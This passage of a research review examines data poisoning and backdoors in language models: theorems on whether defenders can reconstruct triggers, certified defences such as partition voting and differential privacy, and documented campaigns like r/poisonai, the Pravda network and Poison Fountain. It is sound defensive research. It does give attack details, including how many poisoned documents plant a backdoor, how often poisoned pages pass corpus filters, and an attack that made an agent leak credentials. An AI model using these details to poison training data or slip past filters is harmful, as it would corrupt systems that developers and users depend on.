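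In the proof, a successful attack starts with labelled examples of V and ends with a model that misbehaves on inputs that satisfy V. Checking whether the model misbehaves on an input therefore shows whether the input satisfies V, so the attacker's training procedure has learned V from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V just as accurately. If no efficient procedure can learn V, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either.

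A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key has to appear in the input, a defender who sees the inputs can read it. If it doesn't, the key can affect the parameters only through the labels, and the same proof applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The other rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and learning such a rule is a problem related to modern cryptography. Both sides were about 50% accurate on it, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

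Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% for triggers based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for combinations of words. These triggers can evade particular detectors, but a defender with enough examples can learn them almost as well as the attacker's model does.

The results differ mainly in what they allow each side.

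| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Answers to queries | The backdoor is undetectable |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers in training | Parameters and training data | The backdoor is undetectable |
| Christiano and colleagues | The choice of function | The function and one input to check | Defence is possible for learnable classes and impossible for some richer ones |
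| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | Parameters and labelled examples of the trigger | The defender can reconstruct the rule |

### Whether a defender can get the examples

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs. An auditor usually has none, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to a model's parameters doesn't supply them.

In one experiment the defender had to find the examples. The rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. An existing search method proposed inputs that might contain them, and the defender labelled each input by checking whether the poisoned model misbehaved. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the number needed rose roughly threefold, or about one step on Kaneko's scale. Some runs with nine strings, and most with ten,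 failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

The search was also easier than a real audit because it used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced as its target. An auditor who doesn't know what the attacker wants has no such target, and the gradient searches in *ToxScreen* failed even when the auditor knew the unwanted behaviour.

A developer whose corpus contains poison already has the attacker's examples, which the theorem requires, but doesn't know which documents they are. The theorem shows that learning the rule from those documents would be no harder for the developer than for the attacker, but it doesn't make them easier to find.

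The theorem is more useful after an attack has come to light. If a developer gets enough triggered inputs from user reports or its own logs, it can train a classifier to recognise others, including versions nobody has seen before. The number of inputs required would not grow with the corpus unless the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed also grew. The computation might grow, because the proof allows the defender to repeat the attacker's whole training procedure, which for a backdoor planted in pretraining means another pretraining run. In Kaneko's experiments, the defenders and attackers both fine-tuned an existing model, which takes much less computation. The experiments therefore don't show whether fine-tuning would be enough to reconstruct a rule learned in pretraining.

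The proof also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret, instead of only choosing their labels. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy this way, but the theorem does not rule one out.

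## Proofs that bound the effect of poisoned data

Kaneko's theorem helps developers who already have examples of an attack. Developers without examples can instead leave the poison in the data and train the model in a way that provably limits the poison's effect. Researchers call the proof a certificate when it applies to a particular answer from the model. The answer's certified radius is the largest number of training examples, k, that an attacker could have changed in any way while the proof still guarantees the same answer.

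A bound on average error can hold even when a backdoor causes errors on rare inputs. A certificate avoids this weakness because it covers one input at a time. But it guarantees only that poison did not change the answer, so a wrong answer can still have a large certified radius.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into S parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the models' most common prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model changes only if its data changes.

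Suppose the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. One added or removed example can change at most one vote. At worst it moves that vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After k changes the lead is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the answer cannot change if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The lead can't exceed S, so even a unanimous vote tolerates fewer than S/2 changes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part.

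More parts allow a larger radius but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
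| Digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to classify that 20 images are enough to train a useful voter. With photographs, splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 made the models so much worse that their votes were more divided and the radius shrank. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger radii by using each example in several overlapping parts.

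Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method also covers backdoors. This holds provided that the trigger would not work on models trained without poison. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because they count the votes on each input as it arrives, with any trigger already in it. The guarantee fails if the attacker has planted more than k examples. Poison in nearly every part could produce a unanimous vote for the attacker's answer, and the certificate would then appear very strong.

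### What it would take to tolerate 250 documents

To tolerate the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer must split the corpus into at least 501 parts, even if every vote is unanimous. With a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, each part would contain about 30 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the developer would have to run 501 of these models to produce each answer.

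Together the 501 models have about 750 billion parameters, as many as a single model trained on the whole corpus at the same ratio of data to parameters. Answering would therefore take about as much computation as with the single model, but training would take only about one five-hundredth as much. The main drawback is that the 501 models together would be less capable than the single model. Voting made weak digit classifiers much more accurate, but it cannot supply knowledge that most of the models lack.

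Real votes are rarely unanimous. If the winner typically gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up gets 20%, the lead is 60% of S. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents then requires splitting the training data into 835 parts, and each model would have only about 900 million parameters.

The number of parts, S, depends on how many poisoned documents the developer wants to tolerate, not on the size of the corpus. If the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the corpus grows, S can stay constant too, and each part gets larger. The table assumes unanimous votes and 20 tokens per parameter.

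| Corpus | Poisoned documents tolerated | Parts | Tokens per part | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 250 | 501 | 30 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 150 trillion tokens | 250 | 501 | 300 billion | 15 billion |
| 150 trillion tokens | 2,500 | 5,001 | 30 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 15 trillion tokens | 1,300 | 2,601 | 5.8 billion | 290 million |

In the third row, the number of poisoned documents grows with the corpus, and the extra data brings no improvement. The last row assumes comments on a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider the upper limit for automated commenting. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, about 1,300 of those comments would reach the training set, so withstanding 250 poisoned documents is a modest target for this defence. Even when S stays constant, each protected model has only 1/501 as much data as a competitor's unprotected model.

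A web pipeline also makes it harder to limit each poisoned document to one vote. During deduplication, a planted near-copy might displace a clean page, which counts as two changes. If another model rewrites a planted page in several versions, they may land in different parts. A developer could assign data by web domain, keeping everything from one site, including rewritten versions, in the same part. An attacker who owned a single site would then control one vote however many pages the site held, but someone who posted comments on many sites would still reach many parts.

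### How much poison an ideal learner could tolerate

Other defences might need fewer sacrifices than voting, but there may be a limit to how much better they can do. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose such a limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a given question correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

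The reasoning behind the conjecture is that if learning takes at least n examples and one example in n is poisoned, a sample of that minimum size will contain one poisoned example on average. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only for a few simple problems. In one of them, there are m unrelated inputs, each with its own label to memorise. A learner needs roughly m examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input. An attacker needs to tamper only with the examples that show this input, about N/m of the N training examples.

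Voting comes within a constant factor of the limit if its models learn from as few examples as possible. The developer splits N training examples into N/n parts of n examples each, and the vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to the number of parts. A model that needs fewer examples can learn from a smaller part, so the developer can make more parts and the vote tolerates more changes. Wang and colleagues added altered copies of the training images, which roughly doubled the certified radius on the photographs and more than tripled it on a set of road signs, at similar accuracy.

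If the conjecture is right, more clean data could make a model harder to poison. For a question that takes 1,000 examples to learn, an ideal defence could tolerate on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples in a set of a million and 10,000 in a set of ten million. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model at every corpus size they tested, so ordinary training doesn't seem to benefit from more clean data in this way, but other training methods might.

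However, developers enlarge their corpora partly to teach models harder things, for which n is larger. If an ability takes the whole corpus to learn, n is close to N and the limit is about one poisoned example. Rare facts are also hard to protect. If only 200 documents in a billion mention a fact, at most 200 of 501 models will have seen it, and voting can't certify the answer against 250 changes unless the other models guess correctly. Voting is better suited to protecting behaviours that probably take far less data to learn, such as refusing a harmful request or ignoring a meaningless string.

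One way to make n small is to start with a model that already has most of the abilities it needs. Levine and Feizi found early evidence of how much this helps. They assumed that an attacker could change only the labels of the photographs, so every model could first learn from all the images without labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89% accurate and tolerated up to 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. For a language model, the equivalent is to trust the pretrained model and divide only the post-training data.

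### Certificates for generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies voting to post-training. Generated answers are hard to certify because each token depends on the earlier ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the second. There are also too many possible answers to consider each one.

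A proof can guarantee stability or validity. Stability means that an attacker cannot change any token of the answer. Validity means that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer, though harmless changes may be possible. Stability is often stricter than necessary. For example, cleaning instructions must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, but safe instructions can begin with either "You" or "To".

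Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many changes an attacker needs to make a chosen token win. It assumes the attacker uses the most efficient strategy, which is to move votes to the chosen token, first from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" gets ten votes, "I" six, "That" three and "Sure" one. The lead is four, so stability holds against only one changed vote. To make "Sure" win, the attacker could move four votes to it from "Sorry", leaving "Sorry" and "I" with six each and "Sure" with five. A fifth changed vote ties "Sure" with the highest remaining token, and a sixth puts it ahead. Validity therefore holds against four changed votes, whichever way the system breaks ties.

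For longer texts, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the harmful text up to each point and calculate whether the next harmful token could win the vote. The models can also vote on whole phrases. Voting on five-token phrases cut the computation for validity to about a fifth and gave similar guarantees in their tests, but votes on much longer phrases would be split among slightly different wordings.

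#### Tool calls

In the largest test, the models had to choose which software tool to call in response to a request. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each, using LoRA. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful. The median certified radius was 249, or 0.5% of the examples. This is the maximum possible with 500 votes, so the models must have voted almost unanimously in at least half of the test cases.

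The vote chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker did not report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by dividing the data is unknown.

A radius of 249 is larger than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but smaller than the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed to make an agent leak credentials. They attacked a single model, though, and a vote among several models would presumably be harder to corrupt.

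Training all 500 models and putting them to use took less than two hours on one graphics processor. However, running the models one after another increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. With enough processors to run them all at once, it would return to about 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of their computation and made responses about six times faster, but it reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

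#### Safety training

Ghitu and Wicker also divided a public set of preference data into 20 parts and used it to train models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With 20 votes, the radius cannot exceed nine changes. Against nine changes, simple voting certified the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A second round of voting between the leading tokens raised this to between 42% and 62%. The certified part of an answer averaged about one token or less.

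The validity guarantees were much stronger, particularly when 100 prompts were certified together. An attacker who can make nine changes must then use the same nine against all 100 prompts, and changes that affect one answer may not affect another. The table gives the results for nine changes. The first two columns of figures show how often an attacker provably could not make the model start the unsafe answer, and the last two show the average number of unsafe tokens ruled out.

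| Model | First token, each prompt alone | First token, 100 prompts together | Tokens, each prompt alone | Tokens, 100 prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 55% | 99% | 9.2 | 22.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26% | 96% | 8.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 39% | 93% | 8.6 | 21.2 |

The figures for 100 prompts together are useful to a developer who wants to limit the total harm from an attack. They do not guarantee that any particular user will get an uncorrupted answer, because the proof limits how many of the 100 answers an attacker can corrupt but does not identify which ones. If an attacker targets a single prompt, only the weaker limits for individual prompts apply.

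Voting also worked against a real attack far outside the certified range. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen company, person or subject after a trigger. At its most successful, the attack worked 40% to 49% of the time on a single model and less than 6% of the time on the vote. On one of the three models, the attack was much weaker even without voting, with at most 13% success.

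About 10% of the examples in each part were still poisoned, so a lower poison rate cannot explain the improvement. But each model saw only a twentieth as many poisoned examples and trained for a twentieth as many steps, so the improvement fits the finding that many backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples.

All these certificates apply only to post-training data. The models share a pretrained base, and a backdoor in that base could corrupt every vote. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. Their certificates for ordinary test prompts do not cover the same prompts with a trigger added, so a developer worried about backdoors would have to calculate a certificate for every request the deployed model receives.

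### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach and needs only one model. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing personal data, by limiting how much any single record can affect the result. In the usual method, the developer caps the influence of each example on each update and adds random noise. A training procedure has this property if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible models,

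P(model from D is in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in the set) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for a small chance of failure.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that differential privacy also limits poisoning. If δ is zero, each record the attacker changes multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε).

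Suppose that training on clean data had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that obeys a certain trigger. With ε = 1, one poisoned record could raise this chance to at most 2.7 in a million, and ten could raise it to at most about 2%. With 14, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. With 250, the limit is about 10^108 times the original probability, which is useless unless that probability was extremely small. To ensure that 250 poisoned records at most double the probability, a developer would need an ε of about 0.003.

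Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on simple differentially private learners. The attacks worked when the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the proof allows, so differentially private training may resist poisoning better than the proof guarantees.

#### The largest models trained this way

Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, is the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still used the model to study private pretraining.

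The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents. With δ above zero, the allowance for failure also builds up, and k changes can add as much as

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

to the probability of an outcome. For VaultGemma's values this exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, so the bound gives no protection beyond 12. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fill at least 410 sequences. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe the same limitation in terms of facts. The model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

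Even this limited protection required much more computation and made the model less capable. Because the noise requires very large batches, VaultGemma trained on about 518,000 sequences in each of its 100,000 steps. That is some 53 trillion tokens in total, or about four passes over its 13-trillion-token data set. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters. Sinha and McKenna recommend training a much smaller model than one would without privacy. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size.

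Private fine-tuning takes much less compute. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff*, for example, applied it to a model with 6 billion parameters. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) had already matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on a smaller model while changing less than 1% of its parameters. *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) saves memory by moving the parameters in random directions and using the private data only to decide how far, so it needs to add noise to only one number per step. But the guarantee from private fine-tuning still weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records, and it does not cover the data used in pretraining.

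### Bounds on the training process

A developer could also try to calculate directly how far poison might move a model's parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this for one model trained in the ordinary way. The method tracks, throughout training, a region that contains every set of parameters the model could reach under any permitted change to the data. If every model in the final region gives the same answer to an input, the method certifies that answer.

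At each step the region must allow for poison in the current batch and for the effects of all earlier poison, because a model with slightly different parameters also learns differently from clean examples. The exact region soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so Sosnin and colleagues replace it with a simpler one that is guaranteed to contain it. The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. This is fast, but it ignores the connections between parameters, so the region can become much larger than necessary. More precise versions require solving difficult optimisation problems during training.

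The proof assumes that the attacker cannot affect the starting parameters, the training settings or the order of the data. Relaxing these assumptions makes the calculation slower and the bounds looser. The research focuses mainly on simple feed-forward networks. Language-model training involves far more parameters and often hundreds of thousands of steps, and any unnecessary growth in the region carries over from one step to the next.

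Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with voting. The guarantee from voting assumes that one poisoned example can completely control a model. If a developer could prove that corrupting each model takes at least ten examples, voting with the same number of models would tolerate roughly ten times as much poison.

### Which guarantees developers can afford

Guarantees require the least computation for classifiers, such as those that screen requests or training data, because these models are small and choose among a few answers. Wang and Feizi further reduced the computation needed for training by making each model narrower as the number of parts increased. On 1.3 million small images, training 16 narrow models took a total of 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for one wide model, but classifying the test images took about six times as long.

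Lelle's attack on a safety classifier needed at most about 25 poisoned examples, which a unanimous vote of 51 classifiers would tolerate. But that classifier had only 546 clean training examples. Dividing them among 51 classifiers would leave about 11 each, so the developer would probably need to collect more. Screening a whole corpus with 51 classifiers would also take a lot of computation. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training their language model, so 51 classifiers of the same size would take about 42%.

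Lin and colleagues prove that their method for image classifiers must detect a poisoned training image under certain conditions, and they also limit its rate of false alarms. The method adds random noise to each training image and flags the image if its predicted class probabilities hardly change, since a strong trigger keeps working despite the noise. To use it, the developer needs a set of images known to be clean.

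Voting among fine-tuned models is practical when a few decisions matter much more than the rest. An agent could use a single model for most of its work and consult 500 fine-tuned copies only before it transfers money or deletes files. Consulting them would take 150 seconds on one processor, which might be acceptable for a bank transfer but not for a conversation. Differential privacy adds no computation when the model answers, and it is becoming easier to use. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk, presented Google's open-source software for it. However, differential privacy provides a useful guarantee against only a handful of poisoned records.

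Developers currently have no practical way to get a useful guarantee for a whole frontier model. Training with differential privacy would set the model's abilities back by years, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover 250 poisoned documents. Using voting would mean replacing the model with hundreds of small ones.

A developer could still gain some practical protection by splitting the data into a few large parts. With five models, each trained on a fifth of the data, the proof covers only two poisoned documents. But 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in any model Souly and colleagues tested, and an attacker would have to corrupt three of the five models. That would take more than 300 documents if the attacker could choose which part each one entered, and about 500 if a secret rule spread them evenly.

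## Reports from deployed systems, developers and governments

Developers can prove little about how well a frontier model would withstand data poisoning, so evidence from systems already in use matters. Several groups have openly tried to corrupt AI systems, and chatbots have repeated some of their fabricated claims. In most documented cases, however, the chatbot seems to have found the false text through a web search while answering, and its training data may have played no part.

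### False answers that came from web searches

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd made-up stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A website called WKNA49 published the story as if it were news. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which generates short answers to search queries, then cited that article alongside an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

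Press accounts disagree about what went wrong. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the claim, while Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* called the answer a hallucination. But DuckDuckGo says Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages and writes its answer from them, with links to one or two, which suggests the claim came from search results. The timing also suggests this. The story put the death on 7 June, and Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the false answer on 25 June. For the claim to have come from training, a developer would have had to collect the story, train on it and release the model within about 18 days.

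DuckDuckGo said that people had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and it fixed the result. DuckDuckGo relies on models from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, so it could not have removed the claim by retraining them.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship. Leading chatbots repeated the claims less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for a new training run, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, not through training as the title implies.

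Companies use similar methods to sell products. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that sellers of peptides had spammed a Reddit group for biohackers to influence AI answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity could count as poisoning or as a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective.

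Screening training data would not have prevented any of these answers. The posts could still reach a later training set, since developers value Reddit as a source. Olmo 3's midtraining data, for example, includes rewritten Reddit posts. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". A developer who knows about the group can exclude it by name from a corpus of any size, but copies on other sites, such as the WKNA49 article, would remain. None of the press reports includes a test of whether any model repeats the group's claims without searching the web.

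### The Pravda network and the dispute over chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it produces no original content. The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

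A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots" (quoted in Meduza, 2025), but many readers took the result as evidence of poisoned training data.

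In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's result. They criticised it for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each location, which produced 416 answers.

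Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the citation to support a falsehood. All 34 responded to narrow claims that mainstream sources had hardly covered, and none came from the three prompts about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce, and find little evidence of grooming.

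The two explanations are compatible, because a network that mass-produces pages will fill some data voids whether or not it targets them. Lawfare attributes some chatbot failures to narratives that spread through fringe sites until they appeared in search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but argue that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, which is evidence about the network's intentions more than its effect.

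Their figures also don't show where most of the false answers came from. By their percentages, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21, while almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. At least 17 false answers therefore did not use a Pravda link as support. The chatbots could have taken those claims from other websites, learned them in training or invented them. Asking the same models the same questions with web search switched off would help distinguish these possibilities.

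### Propaganda in training data

For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for direct evidence about training by searching Common Crawl. It found 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 pages in English alone a year later. The network's English-language site makes collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers to follow.

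One Common Crawl release has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if it included all 40,000 English Pravda pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies at rates of 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens, and clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias from their larger models. On that evidence, the Pravda pages are probably too few to change a model's general outlook.

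The network's pages could matter more on obscure subjects, where they may be most of the text available. DFRLab says they will "almost certainly" skew future models, especially in languages with less training text, but its audit didn't test this.

Filtering would probably remove many of these pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also ran ordinary pages from the raw crawl through published filters, and 8.7% passed FineWeb's and 0.2% passed DCLM's. At those rates, about 3,500 of the 40,000 Pravda pages would enter a corpus like FineWeb and about 80 would enter one like DCLM. The 3,500 figure could be too low, because most of the ordinary pages were not in English and FineWeb's filters keep only English. It could also be too high, because the network copies the same material across many sites and deduplication would remove some of it.

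DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had memorised propaganda. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. They could not test content from the Pravda network properly, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's content is newer.

The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. It also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. This is good evidence that state propaganda entered the training data of a major model. It does not show that RT was trying to poison a model, or that a chatbot built on Llama would repeat the claims to a user, since completing a known article is a different task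 from answering a question.

The number of pages a campaign had in Common Crawl was a poor predictor of what the model memorized. Common Crawl had saved the RT article at least 17 times in 2023. It had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of that site's text. Repetition of a single article may matter more than the size of a site, or Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages. A third group of sites, linked to Chinese public-relations firms, used scripts to load most articles. Common Crawl does not run those scripts, so it saved empty pages. Graf and colleagues found the same problem with web advertisements.

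Developers can block known propaganda sites, but those sites' claims may also reach them through sources they trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. Blocking the original domains would not remove a Wikipedia sentence that relied on them.

### Tools that artists and website owners use

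Some people try to damage AI training to protect their own work. Nightshade, released in January 2024, makes small changes to an image that are meant to mislead an image generator trained on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites a finding by Nightshade's developers that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL responded to a chosen prompt. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in five days.

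Downloads are weak evidence of an effect, because they don't show how many altered images people published or whether a developer trained on them. Later research found that protections of this kind weaken when trainers adapt to them or even just enlarge the images. The altered images may have entered the training data of commercial generators, but there is no confirmed case of Nightshade damaging one.

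Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, targets language models. The aim stated on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. A person involved told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, some of them could have much better access to training data than the public, though the project's published method does not require it. Participating website owners pass requests from AI crawlers to the service, which generates new text and code containing deliberate errors for each request.

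Most of the service's output contains real errors, which code filters rarely catch. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 68% of 322 documents checked by hand had at least one defect, such as a false fact or faulty logic. The service's code passed the filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on public code, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary GitHub files. The filters check whether code looks well formed, not whether it works. StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository. Another tool already automates this step.

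Common Crawl is known to contain only 14 pages of the text, all from the service's own address. Pages delivered through participating websites would appear under those sites' addresses. People had disclosed only one such independent site, and Common Crawl had no record of it, so the true number could be much higher than 14.

Nobody has reported training a model on Poison Fountain's output, and Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to its effect. Their documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary from page to page. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues' measurements indicate that this kind of damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. A few thousand pages among billions would probably have no noticeable effect.

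The project also depends heavily on one person, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit group and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Such frequent changes could make a filter trained on an earlier version less effective.

Pages from crawler tarpits have reached Common Crawl in larger numbers. Tarpits trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time rather than to corrupt a model. Common Crawl saved 690 pages from two of them in the first half of 2026, including many duplicates of the same text. Whether such nonsense passes filters depends largely on how it is presented. In one test, changing the formatting and wording of a tarpit's pages moved the share that passed FineWeb's filters between 0% and 91.9%. The page that reached FineWeb shows that such text has entered a released training corpus, but not that it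 has harmed a model.

All these campaigns involve few people compared with the size of the web. Among 931,640 Reddit posts about AI, *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified 3,312 that described or discussed actions against AI. Only 151 of those concerned data poisoning, not counting tools that alter images. The search could easily find mentions of named tools but missed many actions that didn't involve one.

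### No confirmed backdoor in a widely used model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor reaching a widely used model through poisoned training data. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from jailbreak prompts in a public code repository to drop its safeguards, but they inferred this from the model's answers, and one of them wrote those prompts.

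OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert industry that inserts false data and backdoors into large AI models. Its summary is machine-written and names no affected model, so it can't be used to confirm a particular backdoor.

To prove that poisoning caused a model's suspicious answer, an investigator would have to find the poisoned examples in the training data and show that a comparable model trained without them behaves differently. In most cases only the developer could do both.

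The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. A backdoor affects a model's behavior only when its trigger appears, and a user who entered the trigger by accident might take the result for an ordinary mistake. Developers reveal little about their data, and one that discovered poisoned data could have legal or commercial reasons not to announce it. Attackers who want to use a backdoor have a strong reason to hide it. The campaigns that are easiest to study come from people who want attention, and they may differ greatly from covert ones.

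A lack of reported backdoors may be only weak evidence that none exist. Suppose, for illustration, that any hidden backdoor in a popular model has a 10% chance of becoming public within a year. If one such backdoor existed, a year without reports would still be 90% likely. If five existed and came to light independently, it would be 59% likely (0.9^5). A year without reports would then be some evidence against there being many backdoors, but very little against there being one.

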